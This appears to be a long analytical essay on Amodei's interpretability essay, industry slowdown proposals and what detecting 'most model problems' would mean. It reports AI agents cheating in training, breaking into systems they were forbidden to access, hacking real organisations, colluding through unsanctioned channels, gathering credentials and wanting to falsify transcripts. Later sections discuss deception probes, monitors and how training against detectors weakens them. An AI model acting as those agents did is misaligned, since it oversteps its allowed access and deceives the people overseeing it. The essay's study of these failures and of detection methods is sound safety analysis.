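Training helps explain why the model cheated and probed forbidden systems. OpenAI found that both behaviors had increased during training runs that contributed to the main model, and that the model had sometimes earned rewards for them. In one case, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In rare cases, agents in training also learned to contact one another through channels that nobody had given them.

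This means that misalignment and faulty set-up partly overlap as explanations. A model that learns from badly designed tasks to break rules when it is stuck is misaligned, because its developers didn't want that tendency. Better tests would have contained the model but left the tendency in place. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, though in "an outlier scenario", and CyberScoop reported that the company concluded it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The article *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company for still treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

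The incident therefore meets much of Amodei's standard. No researcher had steered the models towards attacking another company, the tendency grew out of commercial training, and the victim was real. It does not show a general intent to deceive people in order to gain power, which Amodei had also found no evidence of. The agents did gather limited power. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group, and others risked failing their tasks to get information for it. But nearly everything they wrote suggested that their goal was to pass a test.

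### Claude's break-ins and the letter to Congress

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three real organisations during tests. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) described the incidents in a letter to the company. The earliest dated from April, and the models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside evaluator that hosted them. According to Axios, Meta later disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

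Faulty set-up explains more of what Claude did than of what OpenAI's agents did. A model that believes it is cut off from the internet could reasonably assume that any computer it reaches is part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote that they were attacking a third party. How far this excuses Claude depends on whether the models noticed signs that their targets were real, and on what they did next.

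The logs might settle that, but Anthropic did not release them. Casar (2026) complained about this in a follow-up letter. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour, but he replied that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. He also wrote that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments without sharing their results.

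Anthropic at first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of "misaligned goals". It later backed away from this position, according to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, discussed in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. On 31 August the company published "Improving our alignment and security efforts", so by then it was at least treating alignment as part of the problem. Amodei replied to Calvin in October, and by Mowshowitz's account he agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better and took responsibility for it.

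"Misaligned goals" is a demanding standard, because a model can have no goal beyond its assigned task and still pursue it in ways that nobody would approve, as most of OpenAI's agents did. Although Anthropic had spent years warning about misalignment, it initially described its own incidents in milder words than OpenAI used for its agents. The cases differ enough to justify some of that contrast, but Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the milder interpretation.

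In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, Amodei counted deception, blackmail and cheating among the evidence that AI systems are hard to control. Some of this evidence came from the sort of laboratory experiment he had discounted nine months earlier. He rejected the view that misalignment is inevitable but called it a real risk that is not trivial to address. He still wanted interpretability as a defence, alongside better training, monitoring and transparency. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously.

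### Which evidence changed minds

In 2026, the evidence that moved people was AI behaviour that harmed someone. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic within weeks of the disclosures, and called for hearings. OpenAI described its incident as a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company said it was also tightening its safeguards because its next model, Astra, was becoming more capable, so the incident was not the only reason for these measures. In September, Amodei himself called for the industry to slow down.

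Amodei expected truly compelling evidence to make a slowdown "just barely possible", and that prediction has held up better than his guess about where the evidence would come from. Greenblatt's prediction that persuasive evidence would probably be behavioural has also held up well, and sixteen months after making it he was helping to document the clearest example. Interpretability researchers have since reported findings about the internals of released models, but none drew a comparable reaction.

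One incident cannot refute a claim about what was most likely, and this one was unusually easy to interpret because the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning. Even those that wanted to falsify their transcripts showed little interest in disguising their thoughts. Amodei's argument is strongest for a model that hides what it is doing, and the Hugging Face case doesn't test the argument for such a model. It also doesn't show whether the reasons the agents wrote down, such as helping their "peers", actually drove their behavior. Examining the main model's activations might help answer that. OpenAI stopped running the model on 25 July and moved its weights into restricted storage.

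## Why did the essay call for a race and not a slowdown, and who answered it?

In April 2025 Amodei thought nobody could hold AI back for long, so he asked people to speed up interpretability instead. In the essay's opening paragraph, he called AI progress "inexorable" and compared it to a bus that people cannot stop but can steer. Less than a year and a half later, he asked the whole industry to slow down.

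### What the argument assumes

The reasoning that leads Amodei from the bus to chip exports has four steps, and each depends on something he mostly takes for granted.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Nobody can stop AI progress, but people can change the order in which its parts arrive | Work on interpretability does not speed up capabilities just as much |
| Market pressure defeats attempts to slow down | Neither companies nor their governments will give up enough of the profit |
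| Export controls can give democracies a lead of one or two years | Chips are what holds China back, and governments enforce the controls |
| Democracies can spend part of that lead on interpretability | Competing companies will wait together, and the extra time will produce better tools |

The last step fits badly with the second. A lead over China does not stop Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from racing one another, and if market pressure prevents every slowdown inside the democracies, they will never use their lead to slow down. Amodei seems to have seen the problem, because he attaches his footnote about stopping a freight train with a toe to the sentence that proposes using the lead this way. His answer, in the same footnote, is that truly compelling evidence of danger could make a slowdown "just barely possible". So the lead, which he calls a "security buffer", is useful only with evidence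 that he says did not yet exist.

A two-year delay would probably be too short by Amodei's own dates unless interpretability research also sped up. If powerful AI were due in 2027 and the democracies used an entire two-year lead to slow down, it would arrive in 2029. His strong bet was that interpretability would become reliable between 2030 and 2035. Both forecasts are loose, and the research could finish early, but the gap helps explain why he asked for both extra time and faster research, and why he gave Anthropic a goal for 2027.

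### Is AI progress unstoppable?

One reader in an online discussion that week stopped reading after two sentences and called the opening propaganda. The reader meant that Amodei, speaking as an expert, had asserted something very convenient for himself without arguing for it, not that he was lying. In the reader's view, the claim was convenient because if AI is coming anyway, a person who makes a fortune by building it bears little responsibility. The reader compared him to a president who starts a war and then says that wars are inevitable and the only question is how to win quickly. The reader added that Anthropic's senior staff rarely explain in public why it is right to speed up a technology they consider so dangerous.

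Another commenter thought it about 80 percent likely that Amodei really opposed a pause, but doubted that he dismissed the idea so quickly in private. The commenter suggested that a company's arguments to governments work best if serious people already assume a pause is not worth discussing.

A third participant defended Amodei, saying that many people argue that nobody can stop AI and that a writer need not repeat their whole case whenever he relies on it. The defender later conceded that "propaganda" was a fair word if Anthropic made a habit of avoiding the question.

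Amodei's financial interest matters here because he supports his claim mainly with his own authority, presenting it as the most important lesson of a decade in the field. The interest doesn't make the claim false, but readers who discount his authority need some other reason to believe it.

The best independent reason to call for a race and not a slowdown is that no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. The numbers below show how well one of them does in each case.

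| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company gains a point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. If a government fine took 1.5 points from any company that raced, racing would bring 2.5 points when the rival slows down and 0.5 when the rival races, so slowing down would be better in both cases.

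The numbers are invented, but they separate two claims that the word "inexorable" combines. Competition explains why one company cannot slow down by itself, but that does not mean nobody can slow them all. Amodei makes the stronger claim in a footnote, where he doubts that any slowdown is possible, even among companies in democracies. For him to be right, governments must also be unwilling to impose the fine or unable to tell who is racing. This is a prediction about politics, on which Amodei's experience of building AI gives him less authority.

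Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, rejects the claim in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because emerging technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation changes where that is. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

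In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since given part of the explanation that his first critic wanted. He admits that a company in the lead also accelerates the field, but argues that it can pull its rivals towards safer practices. When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic thereby draws others into two races at once, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

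### Does interpretability feed the race?

Amodei says his three requests have "few meaningful downsides". He also says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially where customers will pay for explanations, and he tells competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability themselves. He has said that nobody can fight the market, and here he tries to use commercial demand to fund the research.

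The critic who had disputed Amodei's claim about deception took his remark as some reason to reconsider a possible downside of interpretability, that it would help companies build more capable models. Some people had long predicted this, but the critic had doubted it because the tools seemed too weak to compete with ordinary capabilities research. Another commenter was harsher, accusing Amodei of presenting a short-term advantage in capabilities as a safety measure, as if such an advantage never conflicted with safety in a race.

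Interpretability research can advance capabilities as well as safety, even when everyone means well. An engineer who sees why a model loses track of long tasks can fix the fault, which makes the model more reliable but also lets it do more work without supervision. Commercial motives may steer the research too, since a bank will pay for an explanation of a mortgage decision long before anyone pays to find out whether a model is hiding its aims. The first step of Amodei's argument therefore needs evidence about whether safety or capabilities gains more, and he gives none. This doesn't show that interpretability does more harm than good.

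Some safety advocates prefer coordination for a different reason. They argue that enough coordination between companies and countries would prevent a disaster by itself, but that no amount of interpretability would guarantee this. Amodei could reply that this guarantee is useless if nobody can achieve that much coordination, so the dispute still depends on whether a slowdown is possible.

Other readers thought the essay already called for a slowdown. People in AI safety had long discussed a short, well-timed one in which companies would move staff and computing power to safety work, and one commenter saw the security buffer as the same idea under a new name. The critic of the deception claim called it a conditional pause and was glad to see it. They had a point, since Amodei's plan has the democracies hold back for a while just before truly powerful AI if they are far enough ahead of China.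 He rejects slowing down earlier or without that lead.

### What became of the three requests?

**Research.** Anthropic had already begun to act on this request when Amodei made it. A week earlier, it had joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. *Reflections on Dario Amodei's Urgency of Interpretability* mentions this as Anthropic's first investment. In 2026 OpenAI made its own arrangement with Goodfire. Google DeepMind changed its research strategy but kept working on the subject, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a free set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models.

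Amodei asked rivals to give interpretability more of their resources. Free tools and deals with a startup show continued interest, but they don't show that any company moved many researchers into the field, or that the essay persuaded it to.

California came closest to granting the essay's request for disclosure. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. But it does not require them to say how they use interpretability, the detail Amodei had singled out in the essay. Amodei later wrote, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, that Anthropic played a key role in the law and had argued for a stronger version when AI regulation was very unpopular.

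The US government backed interpretability research, Amodei's first request, but not disclosure, his second. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 noted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

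In 2025 Amodei thought it was too early for the law to require even the "brain scans" he hoped for. By June 2026 he wanted much more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

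Anthropic's lobbying did not always match Amodei's essays. That autumn, a draft bill the company had shared with Congress leaked, and Mowshowitz reported that it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded in October that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

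**Export controls.** The American government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China days before the essay appeared, then relented that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. OpenAI stopped supporting the controls, according to Mowshowitz. Amodei was still asking for tighter rules in November 2026, when he backed three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

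The United States still leads, but probably not by the one or two years that Amodei hoped for. In late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. That comparison may understate the lead, because American companies had stronger unreleased models. It also doesn't show that the controls failed, since without them China might have caught up. But a lead of some months gives the democracies less time than Amodei planned for.

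### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei changed his position in stages. In January 2026, he still described AI as a rite of passage that was "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 4 June, Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", which argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, writing that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must settle the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

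In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among the signatories, together with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Signing was a modest step, since a person can support building these tools without wanting to use them yet.

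On 12 September Amodei asked the industry to use it. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and cited two developments that had convinced him.

The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason, and that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control what they were building. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) had already disputed in June the claim that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

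The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei granted that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worried that within six to twelve months, more capable but equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every leading company should act as though the incident had been its own.

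His proposal has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this might break competition law, so they would need the government's help.
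3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, laptops and a contract that let them publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei conceded that in the company's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The evaluators also provide a way to check what a company is doing, which the fine in the earlier example lacked and which anyone would need in order to penalise a company for racing.

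Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to advance alignment. Ball lists the four areas Amodei wanted the time for: careful day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability, and testing. Amodei again compared interpretability to a brain scan, but it was now one of several uses for the time. In 2025 he had proposed using the lead for interpretability, and added only in a footnote that other ways of reducing risk should benefit too. Ball complains that the knowledge from all four areas stays inside the companies and does not reach the people who must decide whether to trust a model.

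He also wrote that he had not supported the best-known call for a pause, a 2023 open letter, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Other opponents of an early pause similarly argue that alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to examine before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and that much of the theory they produced has been of little use for modern models.

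This is a reasonable objection to the 2023 letter, but Amodei gave a different reason in 2025. He believed that slowing down was nearly impossible, although by then he had a use for the extra time. He wanted to finish the "MRI for AI", and he wanted the same amount of time to do it, one or two years.

That obstacle now looked smaller. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the proposal, according to Karpf, and Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the idea was gaining support. But a chief executive risks very little by agreeing in public. The promises that followed are better evidence than these statements, because a company loses out in the market when it gives something up.

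### How much slower?

On 30 November Amodei published the sequel, which outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model and open it to outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government control the pace of development more generally. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the model posed an unacceptable danger to the public.

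Under the limit on self-improvement, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version at once. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

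Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
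| Anthropic's 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The first estimate rests on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. The third figure is so small largely because Anthropic would continue its research during the delay and could use better methods in the later run. Lifland's group thinks its calculation slightly underestimates this effect. The November promises would add only weeks, whereas Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

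Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposed that six more generations of Claude stood between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 84 days.

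Anthropic's promises are more useful as evidence about the market. Only weeks after its shares went on sale, the company announced that it would delay its next model, and Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have judged the delay harmless. Still, the market pressure against slowing down doesn't look overwhelming in this case.

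In October 2026, Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals. It also set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on what governments should do about the pace of AI development. The company wrote that its existing proposals aim to block dangerous systems, but that speed itself could become an important risk. It can meet the deadline either by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to.

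### Did Amodei abandon his argument?

The case that Amodei changed his mind rests on how much his plan changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 he expected democracies to slow down only near the end, when they had enough of a lead to do so and still defeat their authoritarian adversaries. He also said that market pressure would probably defeat any slowdown. In 2026 he proposed one in detail, asking democracies to slow down at once and seek agreements with those same adversaries.

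But the condition about compelling evidence in Amodei's 2025 footnote covers much of this, because one of his two reasons in September was an attack on a company by autonomous agents. He never said the attack met his condition, but he treated it much as though it had. He also still holds a weaker form of his belief about the market. He doesn't expect companies to restrain themselves for long, which is why he wants a law and a way around the competition rules.

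The footnote does not cover his other reason, faster progress, which is not evidence that AI is misaligned because even a perfectly obedient system could speed up research. Faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix a problem, which was the worry behind the whole 2025 essay. In that essay he used the worry as a reason to speed up interpretability, and in 2026 he also used it as a reason to slow down everything else.

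His view of what people can do has changed more than his view of the dangers. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, and this is the position that matters most to his critics. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks safety needs many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, and does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

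A domestic slowdown with a modest lead might work if Amodei is right that a year or two could be enough, but if Lifland is right, no such lead is long enough and an agreement with China is necessary. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But earlier in 2026 the company dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not adequately assure safety, so whether it stops now depends on its leaders' judgement at the time.

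## What would it mean to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027?

Amodei states the goal in half a sentence of the essay. He writes that Anthropic is "doubling down on interpretability" and aims to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He puts the goal in quotation marks, as if quoting an internal plan, but doesn't give a source or say how anyone would know that Anthropic had reached it. Nearly every word in the goal can be read in a way that makes it fairly easy or very hard to reach.

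### The wording

"The Urgency of Interpretability" comes closest to defining "problems" when it lists what a "brain scan" of a model should find. The list runs from tendencies to lie to "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole, and much more", so both poor arithmetic and a plan to seize power would count. It also leaves open whether a problem is a lasting tendency or a single event, such as one made-up citation.

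Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment known to the company from misalignment that isn't, and pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. A tool that reads activations could detect pervasive misalignment well and still miss a tendency that is inactive during the scan. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

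To show that a method detects "most" problems, researchers would need to know how many problems a model has, and nobody knows that number. Finding 30 problems would mean finding most of them if the model had 40, but only a tenth if it had 300. Researchers know the total only when they have planted the flaws themselves, as in an auditing game. They must also decide whether to count kinds of problem or individual cases, and whether a serious problem should count for more than a trivial one.

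A reliable test misses few real problems and raises few false alarms, but Amodei gives no figure for either. Even a good result is hard to interpret without knowing what share of problems the test misses. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97 percent pass rate means something different if the test catches 60 percent of faults than if it catches 99 percent. If there are no false alarms, 5 percent of cases were faulty in the first situation and just over 3 percent in the second. Amodei expects interpretability scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models, so errors could affect decisions about release.

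Amodei hopes that the finished "MRI" will work on "even very advanced AI", but he doesn't specify which models the 2027 goal covers. A tool that worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model in which researchers traced the Dallas example, might not work on the models Anthropic sells in 2027. Anthropic also can't scan its rivals' models unless they give it access to the weights.

The goal is for "interpretability" to do the detecting, but Amodei also wants to use it "in tandem" with methods of training and aligning models. In practice, it is hard to tell which method led to a discovery. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how an apparent gain from seeing inside a model may come from getting the model to reveal more in its answers. A fair test therefore needs a comparison team that can question the model but not look inside it. The comparison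 may also change over time, since Lindsey reports a growing worry at Anthropic that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models improve.

Strictly, "by 2027" means before the year begins, which gave Anthropic 20 months from the essay's publication. Many people would take it to mean by the end of 2027, which gives 32 months. The extra year matters because the field changes quickly. Amodei wrote that a year before the essay, nobody could trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it.

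### How the press reported it

Several headlines described a much larger goal. Gülen wrote that Anthropic wanted to "decode AI" by 2027, ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* said Amodei aimed to "understand AI models" by then, and Tech Newsday ran *Anthropic Aims to Demystify AI Black Boxes by 2027* (2025). The Sequence's *The Need for AI Interpretability* described the goal as tools that can "reliably reveal what's going on inside a model". Digital Watch's headline, *Anthropic aims to decode AI ‘black box’ within two years*, conflicts with its own article, which says that the brain scans could take five to ten years.

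Gülen and ITdaily did report the narrower goal further down in their articles. But both wrote that Anthropic wanted to detect most problems, without saying that it aimed to do so through interpretability. As they described the goal, the company could meet it just by writing better behavioural tests.

Detecting a problem is also different from understanding a model. A probe can flag a deceptive answer even though nobody knows how the model produced it, while the Dallas experiment explained part of a model's reasoning without detecting anything wrong. Anthropic could therefore reach its goal without understanding most of how its models work, though readers who remembered only the headlines would think it had failed.

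### Three dates that don't quite fit

Amodei forecast powerful AI as early as 2026 or 2027, and a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). The goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is hard to reconcile with the later date for the MRI.

Amodei describes the goal and the MRI in similar words. The MRI is a "sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems", and the brain scan has "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues". If this is the same achievement as reliably detecting most model problems, he gave his company a deadline three to eight years earlier than the dates he was willing to bet on. Companies often set ambitious targets, and the word "within" in his bet allows for early success, but the essay never describes the goal as a long shot.

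The dates make more sense if the 2027 goal is a weaker milestone than the full MRI. Detecting a problem is easier than diagnosing it, and a tool for 2027's models would not have to work on every later model. Anthropic would then first develop a screening test that is good at finding the more common faults, and complete the MRI some years later.

Powerful AI may therefore arrive before the tool that the essay's argument needs. If it arrives in 2027, that year's models will be the "very advanced" ones, and developers will have only the screening test for them until the MRI is ready. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That means 2027 or 2028, so the gap between powerful AI and the MRI could now be as short as two years. The "extra year or two" he asked for in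 September, quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), would close that gap only if the 2028 date for powerful AI and the earliest date for the MRI both proved right.

### What a 90 percent detection rate would achieve

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing figures. All the numbers in these examples are invented for illustration.

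Suppose a model has 20 independent problems and a test catches each of them 90 percent of the time. On average the test finds 18, which anyone would call most. The chance that it finds all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent.

A developer could comfortably meet the goal and still have only about a 12 percent chance of finding every problem. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the test would have to catch each problem about 99.5 percent of the time. These figures assume that each problem is missed independently, but problems that depend on the same poorly understood part of a model would tend to be missed together. That makes finding every problem more likely than 12 percent, but it also makes missing many at once more likely.

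False alarms matter most when the problem is rare. Suppose that 1 case in 100 is deceptive, that a tool detects 90 percent of those cases, and that it also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the honest ones. In 10,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percent.

Staff who followed up every alarm would investigate five or six honest cases for each deceptive one. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, since only 10 of the 9,415 cases without one are deceptive, or about 1 in 940.

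Existing probes already produce some such false alarms. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, probes trained on simple examples separated one model's deceptive answers from its honest ones very well, but they also reacted to some scenarios that were merely about deception. For example, a model helping a novelist write a con man's dialogue might trigger one.

One remedy is to combine tools. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* suggests that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. If two tools with the figures above both had to flag a case before anyone investigated it, they would jointly flag 81 deceptive cases and about 25 honest ones, so 77 percent of the cases investigated would be deceptive. However, they would miss 19 deceptive cases instead of 10. These figures also assume that the tools make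 mistakes independently, and two probes trained on similar examples would probably both flag the novelist.

### Why keep the scan out of training?

In his eighth footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, which researchers keep out of training for the same reason schools keep exam questions secret. A pupil who has seen the questions can get full marks without knowing the subject. Ordinary training teaches the model to behave well, and the scan is an independent check on whether it has only learned to look good.

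Training a model directly on the scan's results would quickly destroy that independence. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a developer whose ideas for training an aligned model fail 90 percent of the time. The developer has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. If the developer runs the test only at the end and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, because out of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones.

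Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test, and a small internal change is enough to get a misaligned model past it. The chance of getting an aligned model then probably falls back to 10 percent, the same as with no test. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Asking strangers to translate "I want a million pounds" into French works well until somebody puts the translation on a poster around the corner, where anyone can read it first.

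Amodei also warns against using the scan too often to guide changes during a single production run, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose that a developer scans and retrains a model repeatedly, that a flaw survives every round, and that each time the test has an independent 10 percent chance of missing it. The chance that the flawed model passes at least once in five rounds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent.

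After ten rounds it would be 65 percent. A developer who keeps going can eventually get a clean result by luck, even if the model hasn't learned to hide anything.

In practice, the developer also learns which changes stop the test from flagging a problem, and will tend to choose those whether or not they remove the flaw. Information about the test leaks into training this way, but Amodei expects it to weaken the test much more slowly than training on a score would. A pass or fail carries only one bit of information, while training on a score can adjust the whole model at every step. If the test always misses the same flaws, rather than missing flaws at random, the chance of missing this flaw stays at 10 percent however many times the test is repeated.

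Throwing failed models away doesn't fully solve the problem either. A commenter on the post noted that the developer's ideas may succeed or fail together, because alignment could be so hard that almost none of them work. If none work, five attempts would again give a 41 percent chance of accepting a misaligned model, since each has a 10 percent chance of passing in the post's example. Fixing the number of scans in advance, or keeping one tool unused until the end, at least limits this risk.

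### Is the rule too strict?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the test-set argument the strongest concern about training on a model's internals. But in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, he argues that researchers should find out how much damage such training does. He is more worried about methods that keep updating the probe during training, because they might produce models that are hard to probe.

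Seven months later, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reported experiments that bear directly on his worry. The researchers trained three fairly small models, with probes for harmfulness or dishonesty as the only training signal. When they left the harmfulness probes fixed, the models learned to satisfy the probes and still gave harmful answers. When they kept updating the probes, the models became less harmful or more honest, and the best score on an honesty test rose from 0.47 to 0.75. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had also found that retrained probes kept working, though toxicity is easy to see in a model's output.

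This is good evidence that training on a model's internals doesn't have to make every later test unreliable, but weaker evidence that developers could safely train a leading model this way. When the researchers asked one retrained model for a bomb-making tutorial, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish", and the harmlessness training often produced garbled text. The researchers leave open whether their method would withstand stronger training. New probes also need labelled examples, which developers won't have for a kind of deception they haven't discovered yet.

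One of Nanda's commenters argues that internals may deserve special protection because they are the last thing left to check. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and after that its internals. If the developer trains on the internals and the warning signs disappear, there may be nothing else to check. Nanda replies that interpretability consists of many tools, and some may still work when others fail. He also says it isn't settled that interpretability is useful as a test set at all. If it isn't, the rule against training on internals would protect very little.

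The disagreement with Amodei is smaller than it seems, because his footnote is about production models. Experiments on small models don't break his rule, and neither does Greenblatt's proposal that Redwood Research study ways to remove misalignment by iterating, or even training, against a detector. Greenblatt adds that this is more useful the more robust the detector is. Even *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection to training language models this way in the straightforward form.

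### Is "most" the right measure?

In the example with 20 problems, all of them were equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 18 are ordinary faults, which the test catches 99 percent of the time, and two are forms of deception, which it catches 10 percent of the time. The test still finds 90 percent of the problems on average, but its chance of catching both forms of deception is 1 percent.

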